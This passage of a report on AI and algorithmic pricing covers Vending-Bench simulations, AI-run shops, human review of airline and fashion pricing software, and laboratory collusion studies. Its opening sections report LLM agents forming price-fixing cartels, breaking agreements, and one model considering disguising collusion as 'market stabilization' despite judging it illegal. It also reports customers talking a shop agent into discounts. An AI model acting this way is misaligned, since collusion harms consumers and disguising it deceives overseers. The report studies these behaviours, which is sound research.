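The agents in these experiments only set prices. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents in business, has agents run a whole shop. In its simulation Vending-Bench 2, an agent manages a vending machine for a simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers and handles delayed deliveries, and its score is the average of five runs. In a competitive version called Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email each other, so they can explicitly agree on prices. The instructions can also put agents under heavy pressure. When Andon Labs tested the model Claude Mythos Preview, the prompt included a threat to shut down agents that performed poorly, according to *Andon Labs*, a summary of Anthropic's documentation.

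Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel to fix prices in Arena. A later model, Claude Opus 4.8, behaved better but earned less. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model fell for fraudulent suppliers, often left its machine mostly empty and charged too much in Arena.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports on five Arena runs in June in which the newer Claude Fable 5 competed against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. Although it started cartels, Fable 5 finished last in profit.

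Because five runs are few, Andon Labs ran 24 more in other business simulations of its own. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. This difference is weak evidence, because two models equally prone to form cartels would still produce a gap this large about one time in ten with samples of this size. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to reach an agreement, but the share of its emails about coordination was more than double that of Opus 4.8.

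In its written reasoning during one run, Fable 5 rejected price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered offering a competitor a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". The model often wrote that it was in a simulation, and Andon Labs suggests that this made such behaviour easier for it to justify. It might behave better or worse with real customers, but these tests can't show whether it would.

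The next test, reported in July and August 2026, put Claude Opus 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The agents emailed each other under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). All three paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. After the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, according to TechCrunch, as quoted by Reece (2026).

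Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. It also broke 11 truces across all the runs, while Sol broke two and Kimi one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It wrote that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later made similar proposals anyway, including price floors and giving each seller its own products. Agents may also be able to divide a market without email. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which firms run by language models chose how much of several goods to sell, and came to specialise in different goods without communicating directly.

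These reports mostly count agreements, but an agreement that collapses almost immediately does little harm to customers, and its collapse can even lower prices. Measuring what the cartels cost customers would require comparing the prices they paid with and without them, as in the simpler experiments. The models also sell only to simulated customers, and behaviour varies so much between versions of Claude that results from one version may be a poor guide to the next.

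### Shops with real customers

Real shops run by language models have had more ordinary problems, such as selling too cheaply. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office that sold custom merchandise and engraved tungsten cubes. Claudius lost money at first and let employees talk it into steep discounts, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Wall Street Journal reporters talked a machine in their newsroom into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

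Customers can talk a language model into a discount, unlike a written rule or a Q-learning agent, which doesn't read their messages. The model accepts text from its owner and its customers through much the same channel, so a customer's message can change the price just as a line in the owner's prompt can. A guardrail outside the model, such as a minimum price that the till enforces, would stop most of this, but an instruction inside the prompt might not.

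By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven real vending machines, with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in total sales, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). In April 2026 the company opened a full shop in San Francisco, Andon Market. The founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and instructions to make a profit. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, hired two people to serve customers and chose the stock and the prices.

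The shop has no price tags. Customers pick up a phone and ask Luna for the price of an item, and Luna compliments their choice before answering. Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), a Polish article drawing on the New York Times, lists a printed mug at $28, a handful of pistachios at $14 and a bar of soap at $10. Luna would have to sell about 268 mugs a month to cover the rent, before paying for the mugs or the staff. A reporter who visited in September found that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast.

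One agent's choices made Luna's prices high, and there was no sign of collusion. But the lack of price tags could matter in a busier shop, because two people asking about the same mug couldn't easily tell whether they were quoted the same price.

### How far have firms gone?

At Andon Market, the agent can quote a price to a customer without human approval. The founders say they monitor every interaction, so people are on the loop, and they opened the shop to study the agent's mistakes rather than to make money from retail. There is little other public evidence on language models that set shop prices without approval.

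Larger companies have begun to use the technology. Fish and colleagues mention generative AI pricing tools at several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, and at Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for second-hand goods. Keppo and colleagues note Delta's announcement that it uses generative AI to determine some domestic fares. These examples don't establish that a language model sets the final price. A company can use such a tool to forecast demand or suggest a fare and still let analysts change the result, as airlines with older systems do. Keppo and colleagues write that these systems are too new to have produced large-scale public data, so outsiders can't yet test whether the high prices in the simulations also occur in real markets.

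## How do people drop out of pricing decisions?

A firm can take people out of its pricing without deciding to. Suppose the lamp shop's manager approves every price the software proposes, spending 30 seconds comparing each with the old price, a rival's price and the stock level. With 20 proposals a day, this takes ten minutes. The shop then adds products and lets the software reprice them more often, until there are 500 proposals a day and checking them the same way would take more than four hours. The manager has other work, so he or she spends less time on each price.

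### The arithmetic of review

Candelon, Andres and Manchon (2026), in *Your AI is already setting prices*, describe an unnamed fashion platform whose software made 17,000 pricing decisions a day. Reviewing a day's decisions at 30 seconds each would take about 142 hours, or 18 people working eight-hour shifts without breaks. One person reviewing them all in a single shift would have about 1.7 seconds per price.

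A single reviewer would also fall behind the software. If the 17,000 decisions come in evenly over 24 hours, about 708 arrive every hour, and the reviewer can check 120. After eight hours, about 4,700 proposals are waiting. The platform recalculated thousands of prices hourly, so the software would have replaced many of the waiting proposals before the reviewer got to them. The platform could hold back every new price until someone approved it, but then it would lose the speed it bought the software for.

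Reviewing every price may also cost more than it saves. If a reviewer costs €30 an hour, each 30-second check costs 25 cents, and 17,000 checks cost €4,250 a day. Say that one price in 500 is wrong and that each wrong price loses the firm €50. A check then saves 10 cents on average, even if the reviewer catches every mistake, so the firm has a sensible reason to stop checking. This calculation assumes that mistakes are small and unrelated, so it doesn't cover a fault that gets thousands of prices wrong at once.

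### How approval becomes a formality

A manager who can't read every proposal can approve them in batches, as staff at the fashion retailer Zalando do. The screen might show 500 changes with an average rise of about 1%. If the software had raised 499 prices by 1.2% and mistakenly cut one lamp from €30 to €3, the average would still be about 1%, and a manager who approved the batch would approve the €3 price without seeing it.

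The default for unreviewed proposals also matters. At first, the old price stays until the manager approves a new one, so a day off only delays the changes. If the shop later sets the software to apply any proposal that nobody rejects within an hour, every proposal made on the manager's day off takes effect. RealPage's software for apartment rents also offered automatic acceptance. At 30 seconds each, one person can read 960 proposals in an eight-hour day, so if there are 17,000 a day, the other 94% take effect unread. The manager is no longer "in the loop", approving each change, but "on the loop", able only to step in and stop one, though the job title and approval screen may be the same.

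Staff have less reason to object to a pricing tool's decisions if the firm judges them on how often they follow it. Suppose an analyst is 60% sure that a price is wrong. Overriding it would gain the shop €100 if the analyst is right and lose €100 if not, so the override is worth €20 on average. But the analyst will get the blame for a bad override, whereas everyone can blame the software for a bad price the analyst accepted. If the firm also tracks acceptance rates, even a good override counts against the analyst. The resulting high acceptance rate is weak evidence that the prices are good, though managers may take it as evidence that the tool no longer needs checking.

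Analysts may eventually be unable to judge a price because they no longer set prices and see what happens when they get one wrong. After two years of approving proposals, an analyst bases their sense of a normal price on the software's past prices, and newer colleagues may never have set a price. If the software has gradually raised the price of a lamp from €30 to €38, a proposal of €39 looks like a small change.

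### Automation bias

Psychologists call it *automation bias* when people rely on an automated aid instead of checking for themselves. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested students on a simple flight simulator. Some watched the gauges unaided, and others had a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the problems it failed to point out, compared with 97% for students without it. Students with the aid also often followed its wrong instructions when gauges they knew to be reliable contradicted them.

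Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and found automation bias in experts as well as beginners. Training and instructions did not prevent it. People monitored automation worst when other tasks competed for their attention, as they normally do for a manager who approves prices between meetings.

Most of these experiments come from aviation and similar fields, so the percentages don't apply to pricing. The problem could well be worse in pricing, because mistakes are harder to spot. A pilot can check the aid against a gauge, but no instrument shows the right price for a lamp, and the effect of a wrong price may take weeks to appear in the sales figures.

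The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an article about industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to handle whatever they could not automate, which is usually the hardest cases. Operators get little practice in between, so even experienced ones may have lost their skill by the time they have to step in. Bainbridge also cited research showing that even motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens.

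Bainbridge also argued that if a computer is used because it can weigh more information than a person, and faster, then a person can't check in real time whether it decided correctly. The person can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. This applies especially well to self-learning agents. A pricing analyst can tell that €3 is a strange price for a lamp, but not that €33.40 should have been €31.80. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may require the most spending on training, but a firm that bought pricing software to save labour is unlikely to want that expense.

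### Delta Air Lines and Fetcherr

Delta has had to explain publicly who controls its fares because members of Congress asked. It uses software from Fetcherr, an Israeli startup, to forecast demand and recommend fares. At airlines, one group of staff traditionally sets a grid of fares and another decides which of those fares are still on sale. Leff (2026) reports in *Delta Will Use AI To Cut Costs* that Delta told investors in November 2024 that it wanted to merge the two jobs and generate a single price for each request. Glen Hauenstein, then Delta's president, compared the AI to a "super analyst" that works continuously.

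Fetcherr was managing 1% of Delta's domestic schedule at the time, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Delta counters AI pricing backlash, insists it hasn't ever used personal data* (2025). Constellation Research's *Delta starting to scale its AI-driven dynamic pricing system* (2025) reported that the system was pricing about 3% of domestic fares by July 2025 and that Delta aimed to reach 20% by the end of the year. Hauenstein said the project was still in a test phase.

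Delta also said it had strict safeguards. When a reporter asked whether these were human or automated, a spokesperson did not immediately answer, according to Fortune's *Delta moves toward eliminating set prices in favor of AI* (2025). Senators Gallego, Blumenthal and Warner wrote to the airline that month, mainly because they feared it would use personal data to set individual fares.

In its reply of 31 July, Delta (2025) denied ever having used, tested or planned such fares. It called the technology a "decision-support tool" for analysts, "who oversee and fine-tune the recommendations". Delta also wrote that it has tens of millions of fares on sale at any time, that it files fares several times a day, and that its software processes thousands of variables at once.

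These numbers make it very unlikely that an analyst approves each fare. Even if Delta had only 10 million fares on sale and 3% of them came from Fetcherr, spending 30 seconds on each Fetcherr fare would take 2,500 hours. At 20%, it would take almost 17,000 hours. This is only a rough estimate, because many fares don't change from one filing to the next and the percentages may not refer to the number of fares on sale. The analysts presumably look at groups of fares or unusual cases, or adjust the system's settings. Any of these would fit "oversee and fine-tune", but they give a person very different amounts of control over the fare a passenger pays.

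Twenty-four members of the House of Representatives asked more precise questions on 5 November 2025, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Chuy García (2025). They asked whether Delta accepted Fetcherr's recommendations by default, whether it adopted any of them automatically, whether the analysts' jobs had changed and what the 20% was a percentage of. Delta again denied that it targets customers with individualised offers, as reported in Black Enterprise's *Delta's CEO Slammed By U.S. Reps Over AI*. That doesn't answer the questions about approval, because software can set fares without human approval even if it uses no personal data.

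A month later, Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, told investors that the airline has hundreds of millions of price points on sale at all times. He said machines had always handled them because "that's the only way you can operate", according to the transcript in FactSet's *Morgan Stanley Global Consumer & Retail Conference* (2025). By his account, people had stopped handling individual prices long before Fetcherr arrived. The new software could take over the work analysts still did, such as deciding how fares should respond when a market changes.

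### Other airlines that use Fetcherr

Fetcherr's chief executive, Roy Cohen, says the system recommends fares and airline analysts "can always overrule the AI", according to Aviation Week's *Generative AI 'Super Analyst' May Change How Airlines Set Prices*. Airlines can also set guardrails, such as price ranges the model must avoid, a company founder explained in Travel Weekly's *Uri Yerushalmi of Fetcherr on how its AI tools suggest fares*. But analysts may never look at most of the prices they can overrule.

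Virgin Atlantic automated the whole process from pricing to publishing on selected routes, the first airline to do so with Fetcherr's software, according to PhocusWire's *Virgin Atlantic partners with Fetcherr on AI driven pricing model*. AviationSource News wrote that publishing fares in real time "eliminates the need for manual intervention" and saves labour.

Fetcherr says that its software manages more than 70% of the Brazilian airline Azul's network and makes over three million fare recommendations a year. At 30 seconds each, checking three million recommendations would take 25,000 hours, or roughly the working year of 14 people. A large airline could afford to hire them. But Fetcherr presents the move of Azul's analysts from day-to-day work to strategy as a benefit, so people may be dropping out here because the airline wants them to do other work, rather than because they couldn't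 check the fares.

### Where the Delta case stands

Delta CEO Ed Bastian said in August 2026 that he prefers "augmented intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" and that people have to stay involved. Delta says AI assists with some of its pricing decisions, according to WSB-TV's *Delta CEO says AI could mean higher profits* (2026). It is unclear from these statements whether Delta reached its 20% target or how many recommendations take effect without a person reading them.

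Delta is also one of the nine companies in the FTC's market study of October 2026. The airlines must identify pricing tools that use personal information, name the suppliers and describe their pricing experiments since January 2021, according to Travel Noire's *Could Airlines Be Charging You More Based on What They Know*. The earliest deadline is 12 December. The replies may show what data the software uses. But the questions focus on personal data, and an airline could answer them without saying how often an analyst rejects a fare.

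### The $23 million book about flies

In April 2011 a colleague of the biologist Michael Eisen wanted to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook by Peter Lawrence. Two sellers on Amazon offered new copies, both for more than $1.7 million. Eisen watched the prices for ten days, worked out what was happening, and explained it in a blog post, *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011).

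Once a day, one seller set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper. The other then set its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Eisen guessed that the second seller didn't have the book and planned to buy the first seller's copy if an order came in, so it needed a higher price to make a profit. Each rule made sense alone, but together they raised both prices by about 26.8% a day.

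At that rate a price doubles about every three days, and a $100 book passes $23 million in less than eight weeks. The more expensive copy reached $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day the first seller's price fell to $106.23, presumably because someone had noticed, and the other seller's rule then lowered its price too. If the second seller had added only 0.1%, both prices would have slowly fallen. A maximum price in either seller's software would have stopped the rise.

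Neither rule involved learning. Each set its price based only on the other seller's price, so the lack of customers made no difference. A self-learning agent would probably have avoided this particular mistake, since it would have recorded no sales at $1 million and tried a lower price.

### One-penny goods

RepricerExpress, a Northern Irish company, adjusted prices for sellers on Amazon's British site. On the evening of Friday 12 December 2014, a fault at the company cut the prices of many of its clients' goods to one penny for about an hour, and bargain hunters quickly placed orders. Amazon cancelled most of them, but some goods had already left its warehouses, and small businesses lost money in the weeks before Christmas.

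This was a software fault in a tool that applied sellers' rules, not a policy the tool had learned. The sellers had bought it so they would not have to watch prices on a Friday evening. The earlier calculation about the cost of checking leaves out failures like this, where one supplier's mistake hits many shops and products at once. A minimum price stored in the repricing tool may fail along with the tool, but a limit in a separate system would still work.

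### Fares in an emergency

Three days after the penny fault, a gunman took hostages in a café in central Sydney. As people tried to leave the area, Uber's software raised fares there to as much as four times the normal level, with a minimum of A$100. This surge pricing doesn't require learning. It raises fares when requests outnumber available drivers, which normally brings more drivers to the area. The software responded as its designers intended, but it had no information about why so many people wanted rides.

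People noticed this fare increase quickly, but at first they made the same decision as the software. Uber publicly defended the higher fares as a way to attract drivers, then changed its mind that day and offered free rides and refunds. Five months earlier, it had agreed with New York's attorney general to cap fares there during emergencies, based on prices from the previous 60 days. With such a cap, staff don't have to choose a fair price during an emergency, but someone still has to decide quickly that there is an emergency.

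Airlines draw similar complaints. As Hurricane Milton approached Florida in October 2024, travellers posted fares that had jumped from $83 to $850 and from $140 to $1,200, according to a letter about JetBlue's pricing from the National Consumers League (2026). These are anecdotes, and the travellers may not have compared identical tickets. Ordinary fare classes, which staff define in advance, could also produce such jumps if thousands of people book at once and the cheap seats sell out, so it's impossible to tell from the prices alone whether a learning system contributed.

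In April 2026, a JetBlue customer on the way to a funeral complained that a fare had risen by $230 in a day. Travel Noire reports that JetBlue replied on X, suggesting that the customer clear the browser's cache and cookies or book in a private window, which implied that the airline tracked customers to set fares. JetBlue deleted the reply and called it one employee's mistake. It also denies the same allegation in a proposed class action. If JetBlue is right, the employee who replied did not know how the airline sets its fares. The incident is well documented, but it doesn't establish that the fare was wrong or that software had learned to raise it.

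### A learning system that seemed to work

Of the recent examples, the fashion platform with 17,000 pricing decisions a day most resembles a failure of learning. Candelon and colleagues write that its AI had learned to use demand, stock, the weather and social media, and that margins rose by 8% in 21 days. More visitors bought something and fewer customers returned their purchases, but three months later sales were down 40%.

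It is only an anecdote. Two of the column's three authors work for a private equity firm, and the third advises companies on pricing. They don't name the platform or explain how they ruled out other causes, such as the season or a new competitor. Plausibly, customers who felt overcharged took a few months to leave, while the software and the managers both relied on short-term results.

A person approving prices one at a time would probably have missed it too. Candelon and colleagues write that each decision such software makes can be defensible, but that firms rarely check the cumulative effect on customers' trust. A coat priced €4 too high doesn't look absurd the way a $23 million textbook does, and good sales figures may support the price.

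## Does a person who can override the algorithm improve the price?

A manager may have information that the software lacks, such as that a bad review of the product will appear tomorrow, but may also be overconfident or in a hurry to clear the shelves. The shop and its customers also want different things from a price change, since the shop wants more profit and customers mostly want a lower price. The evidence on profit comes mainly from fashion retailers, and the evidence on customers from laboratory markets.

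### How overrides work at Zalando

*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two field experiments in which Zalando, the online fashion retailer whose staff approve prices in batches, tested its managers' overrides. Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando.

A new product starts at full price. Later, software sets a discount of between 0% and 70% for each country and week. A forecasting model predicts how many units the product would sell at each of 15 discounts. An optimiser then chooses the discounts that should earn the most profit while meeting a revenue target with the stock available. Guardrails cap the discount and its weekly change so that an uncertain forecast can't cause a sudden jump.

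These prices take effect unless a category manager overrides them. Each manager is responsible for part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear, and can deepen a discount, usually once a week, but can't raise a price. The manager's discount applies in all countries, even where the software had chosen different discounts for different countries.

Pricing managers then approve or reject these changes for each country, in batches that can contain thousands of products. An average category has about 39,000 products. Pricing managers check only whether the overall level of discounts fits the country's targets, so nobody reviews a category manager's choice for a particular coat.

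Managers overrode about 7% of daily prices. Those prices accounted for about 15% of revenue but only 7% of profit, so a euro of sales at an overridden price earned less than half as much profit as a euro of other sales. Managers often step in when a product is selling poorly and stock is piling up, so the lower profit alone doesn't show that they chose badly.

### What happened when Zalando blocked them

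The company began with a pilot that avoided blocking overrides likely to be good. For each override, the researchers predicted the profit margin at the manager's price and at the software's price, then ranked the overrides by the difference. The pilot included only the half that looked worst, which covered 32,897 products in 12 countries. The researchers randomly divided groups of similar products in two. In one half the managers' discounts took effect, and in the other the system blocked them and kept the software's price. The experiment lasted 15 days, and the category managers didn't know about it.

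A larger experiment then covered 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days. This time the system blocked every override in the treatment group. The table shows how blocking changed the results for products that managers had tried to override.

| | Pilot (worst-looking half) | Larger experiment, all overrides | Worse-looking half | Better-looking half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | +36% | +15% | +15% | +15% |
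| Units sold | −65% | −39% | −27% | −50% |
| Revenue | −60% | −38% | −21% | −51% |
| Profit | +237% | −13% (not significant) | +11% (not significant) | −32% |

Huelden and colleagues give the price increases as about 30% and 14%, but these are differences in logarithms, which correspond to 36% and 15%.

A discount can increase sales and still reduce profit. Suppose a coat costs the shop €40, the software prices it at €60 and a manager cuts the price to €45. If ten people buy it at €45, the shop makes €50. If only four buy it at €60, the shop makes €80 on much lower revenue. The overrides in the pilot were often discounts of this kind. The 237% figure is hard to interpret because it expresses the gain as a percentage of the size of the profit or loss that the products would have made with the overrides. One half of the products would have made a profit and the other half a loss, so the gain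 may be measured against an overall loss.

Blocking every override failed to raise profit because it removed good overrides along with bad ones. If a shop's ten worst overrides lose €5 each and its ten best gain €10 each, blocking the worst ten saves €50, but blocking all 20 costs €50. At Zalando, profit on the better-looking half of overridden products fell by 32% when the managers' discounts were blocked. For all overridden products, the 95% interval for the change in profit runs from −29% to +4%. Across the whole range, the great majority of which nobody overrode, revenue and profit each fell by about 4%, which could be due to chance.

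Many bad overrides probably came from applying the same discount in every country. If a coat sells well in one country and badly in another, a manager who cuts the price in both loses profit in the first. Prices varied more between countries when Zalando blocked the overrides, which fits this explanation.

The good overrides are more puzzling because the researchers identified them with Zalando's own forecasts, so the optimiser could presumably have chosen those prices itself. Huelden and colleagues believe that the guardrails stopped it. A forecast might favour a 50% discount when the limit on weekly changes allows the optimiser only 30%, but a manager who knows that the style has gone out of fashion can exceed that limit. They did not test this explanation directly, but if it is right, a good override combines a forecast with a person's reason to trust it.

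Huelden and colleagues suggest using the ranking as a filter that blocks poor overrides and lets promising ones take effect. The larger experiment supports such a filter less strongly than the pilot does. Its worse-ranked half contained the same kind of overrides as the pilot, yet blocking them raised profit by only 11%, with an interval from −9% to +30%. They attribute the lack of a significant result to low statistical power, but low power can't explain such a gap between the two estimates. Part of the gap may arise because the percentages are hard to compare if the pilot's products started from a loss. The pilot's managers had also cut prices much more deeply.

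Both experiments ended after about two weeks and left a lot of clothes unsold. If Zalando later had to clear those clothes at 70% off, some of the pilot's gain would disappear.

### Managers at Zara and in hotels

At Zara, software recommended clearance prices and managers decided whether to use them. Felipe Caro and Anna Saez de Tejada Cuenca studied seven clearance campaigns there in *Believing in Analytics*. According to *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (2023), a summary by Saez de Tejada Cuenca's business school, IESE, managers who followed the recommendations in a pilot increased clearance revenue by almost 6%. Zara then introduced the system worldwide, and managers began to ignore it, sometimes more than half the time. They cut prices when the software recommended no change, or cut them further than it recommended.

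Zara's managers and the pricing software had different objectives. The managers received weekly reports showing how much stock was left, and they were used to clearing it as soon as possible. The software maximised revenue over the whole clearance period, which could mean smaller discounts at first. Managers who departed from its advice more often earned less revenue. This evidence is weaker than Zalando's experiments because the overrides weren't randomly assigned, and a manager with unpopular stock might both override more and earn less.

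Zara's managers were also more likely to override the software when they had too many recommendations to check, falling back on habit. An overloaded manager at the lamp shop would instead accept the software's prices, so lack of time can lead to too many overrides or too few. Zara later changed its dashboards to show managers more clearly how much revenue they had earned, and those who had overridden most then followed the software more often.

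Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner studied hotel managers who receive recommended room prices. According to Huelden and colleagues' summary of the study, the managers may have information that the software lacks, or think they do, but their prices aren't necessarily better than the recommended ones. People also need time and effort to decide on a price, so a hotel may keep an outdated one for a while even if its manager would eventually choose a good one.

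A person can contribute judgement as well as private information. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer built a model that imitated the past pricing decisions of salespeople at a business-to-business company, and its recommendations increased profits in a field experiment. The model learned only from those decisions, so the gain presumably came from applying the salespeople's judgement more consistently than they did.

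### Adjusting good advice

Managers in these companies knew their products and markets, which makes it hard to separate good judgement from good information. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, removed that advantage by giving people the same facts that a statistical model had. Their 292 participants, mostly students in Switzerland, used short profiles of American school students to predict how each had ranked in a maths test, a task unrelated to prices.

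For each block of five profiles, participants chose whether to receive estimates from the model or from another person. The researchers picked almost identical estimates and told participants that both sources were equally accurate on average. One group had to submit the estimate unchanged, while the other could adjust it. The option to adjust estimates made participants more willing to use the model, which they chose 73% of the time with that option and 66% without it.

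Participants' adjustments also made the predictions slightly worse, raising the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentile points. Participants changed 63% of the estimates, so most of them weren't simply approving what they saw. But they made smaller changes to the model's estimates than to another person's, a sign of automation bias.

Rules that require human oversight often rely on people to catch the worst mistakes. In this experiment, participants were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors (60%) than those with smaller errors (64%), and the adjustments they made to estimates with large errors were smaller. This was probably because the largest errors concerned students whose profiles were misleading. Participants who saw only the profile had no information beyond what the model used to suggest a surprising result.

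The loss of accuracy was small, and participants never found out how well they had done. A pricing manager does get sales figures, though these may arrive late and have several explanations. Still, the result suggests that an override is most likely to help when the manager has information the software lacks, such as the coming bad review, rather than just a feeling that €33 looks high.

### Overrides become training data

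If the software learns from sales, an override also affects later prices, because the software uses customers' responses to the manager's price to set them. Chen, Cohen, Miao and Wang study this effect in a paper that CRA, Cohen's consulting firm, summarises in *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026). They find that people and software together can do better than either alone, but only if the person's judgement differs enough from the software's to improve learning and isn't so biased that it cancels out the benefit.

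An override can help with the lamp whose price got stuck at €35. The software's demand line was wrong but happened to predict sales correctly at that price. If the manager changes the price to €30, the software predicts 36 sales but the shop makes 40. A line through the results at the two prices has the correct slope, so the software can now work out that €30 is the best price. An override to €34.90 would have revealed almost nothing, because the prediction there is wrong by less than a tenth of a lamp.

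The same mechanism can mislead the software. Suppose a bad review lowers demand to q = 80 − 2p. The manager reads it and cuts the price from €30 to €25, and the shop sells 30 lamps instead of the previous 40. Software with no record of the review has only data showing lower sales at a lower price, so it may wrongly estimate that raising the price increases sales. The manager's cut is right for this week, but it makes next week's estimate less accurate unless someone also records why the price changed.

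In the analysis by Chen and his co-authors, the timing of an override matters most. Early overrides are valuable because they improve what the software learns, while later ones help mainly by correcting its errors. A manager who stops trying other prices too soon may therefore leave the software with a bad estimate. Later, an override made only out of habit costs the shop money and adds little to what the software learns.

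*Human-in-the-Loop Contextual Bandits for Short-Term Rental Dynamic Pricing* proposes a practical way to handle such data. For each night, the system records both the price it recommended and the price the property manager charged. It learns from the price charged, because guests saw that price, and gives less weight to nights when the manager overrode the recommendation.

Contrary to another of the paper's claims, a manager's approval probably doesn't make old pricing records directly comparable with new ones, even if the manager applies the same standards throughout. If a manager accepts 80% of proposals, and an old rule usually proposed €100 where the new software proposes €120, most of the prices charged will differ. A p-value of 0.000 in a statistical test is normally strong evidence that the old and new prices differ, but the paper cites one as evidence that they match. Past records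 can still help software learn how guests respond to prices, as long as they include the information the manager used.

### Do people keep prices down?

This evidence doesn't show whether overrides are good for customers. At Zalando, overrides made the affected products about 13% cheaper, but managers could not raise prices. Yet prices across the whole range were 0.3% lower when the company blocked overrides. Huelden and colleagues think the software was keeping the overall price level balanced, which would mean that buyers of other products partly paid for the managers' discounts.

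People might help customers more by interrupting algorithms that keep each other's prices high. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, tested this with 300 participants in laboratories in Düsseldorf and Potsdam. Participants played in pairs as rival sellers of the same product, choosing whole-number prices from 0 to 5. In each round, 60 simulated customers bought from the cheaper seller and paid at most 4. Prices up to 2 were competitive, and the sellers' combined earnings were highest at 4. Everyone played five games of many rounds, changing partners between games.

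The available algorithm had learned its policy through Q-learning before the experiment and didn't learn during it. It charges 4 at the start and continues as long as both sellers charge 4. If the rival undercuts it, it charges 1 until both sellers have charged 1 in the same round, then goes back to 4. Two copies of it always charge 4. Participants knew that its goal was to maximise their long-run profit, saw its past performance and practised against it.

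The researchers divided participants equally into three groups. The first set every price by hand. The second could hand over their pricing to the algorithm for a whole game, with no way to intervene. The third could ask the algorithm for recommendations and override any of them. Between 45% and 86% of participants in the second and third groups chose the algorithm, depending on the group and the game, and more did so when they could override it. Both groups used it less as they gained experience.

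| Average market price | First game | Last game |
|---|---|---|
| People set every price | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| People can hand over pricing | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| People can use recommendations | 2.1 | 2.2 |

By the last game, customers paid less in both groups with access to the algorithm than in the group without it. Over all five games, however, prices in the group that could hand over pricing to the algorithm did not differ significantly from those that people set themselves.

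When both sellers handed pricing to the algorithm, prices stayed at 4, but this happened in only about a quarter of markets after the first game. About half the markets had one algorithm and one person, and many of those people repeatedly undercut the algorithm. They charged 3 while it charged 4, then charged 1 along with it so that it would return to 4. This earned them 180 and then 30, an average of 105 a round, which is less than the 120 they would have earned by always charging 4. The algorithm's user earned only 15 a round. Normann and colleagues conclude that these participants were willing to earn less to beat their opponent.

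With recommendations, participants' attempts to raise prices helped keep them low. When the algorithm recommended charging 1 after a price cut, participants chose a higher price in 32–43% of cases. The algorithm would recommend 4 again only after both sellers had charged 1, so these overrides prolonged the period of low recommendations. Some participants also undercut when it recommended 4. Even when both sellers used the algorithm, the average price was only about 2.5.

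Customers benefited here because sellers competed and failed to coordinate, not because anyone protected them. The people without an algorithm gradually learned to charge more, from 2.5 in the first game to 3.1 in the last. A regulator therefore can't assume that removing the software would bring prices down to the competitive level.

### When people write the rules

Two of the researchers, Normann and Werner, also worked on an experiment that found that people raised prices. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026), 966 people recruited online used a dashboard modelled on commercial repricing tools. Each participant chose a starting price and wrote one rule for periods after winning the sale and another for periods after losing it, such as "match the other seller" or "go 1 lower". The rules then ran unchanged against another participant's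 for 50 periods. Each pair played five games and could rewrite their rules between games.

One customer bought from the cheaper seller in each period. Prices ranged from 2, the competitive level, to 10, and the sellers had no costs. All participants could build the same rules but saw different versions of the dashboard.

| What the dashboard provided | Average price |
|---|---|
| No advice | 3.43 |
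| A neutral chatbot | 3.52 |
| A warning about price wars | 4.13 |
| The warning and a chatbot that favoured high profits | 4.15 |
| The warning and three ready-made rules | 4.26 |
| A message recommending one cooperative rule, with a button to select it | 5.28 |

The warning alone raised prices by about 20%. Many commercial tools give sellers similar advice. With the recommended rule, which started at 10 and then matched the other seller, customers paid 54% more than when sellers had no advice. The message and the button had a large effect even though only 40% of the rules in this group were of the matching type, compared with 8% without advice. Sellers who received a warning or a recommended rule tended to start higher and undercut less.

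The advice raised prices even when only one of the two sellers had seen it. The researchers ran everyone's rules from the first game against rules that participants had written without help. Rules influenced by the warning raised prices by 0.33, and those written with the recommended rule on offer raised them by 0.63. These increases are smaller than in the main comparison, so much of the effect probably depends on both sellers getting the same suggestions. A software supplier with many clients could give them all the same suggestions and may profit from doing so. A marketplace that charges a percentage of sales has a similar incentive.

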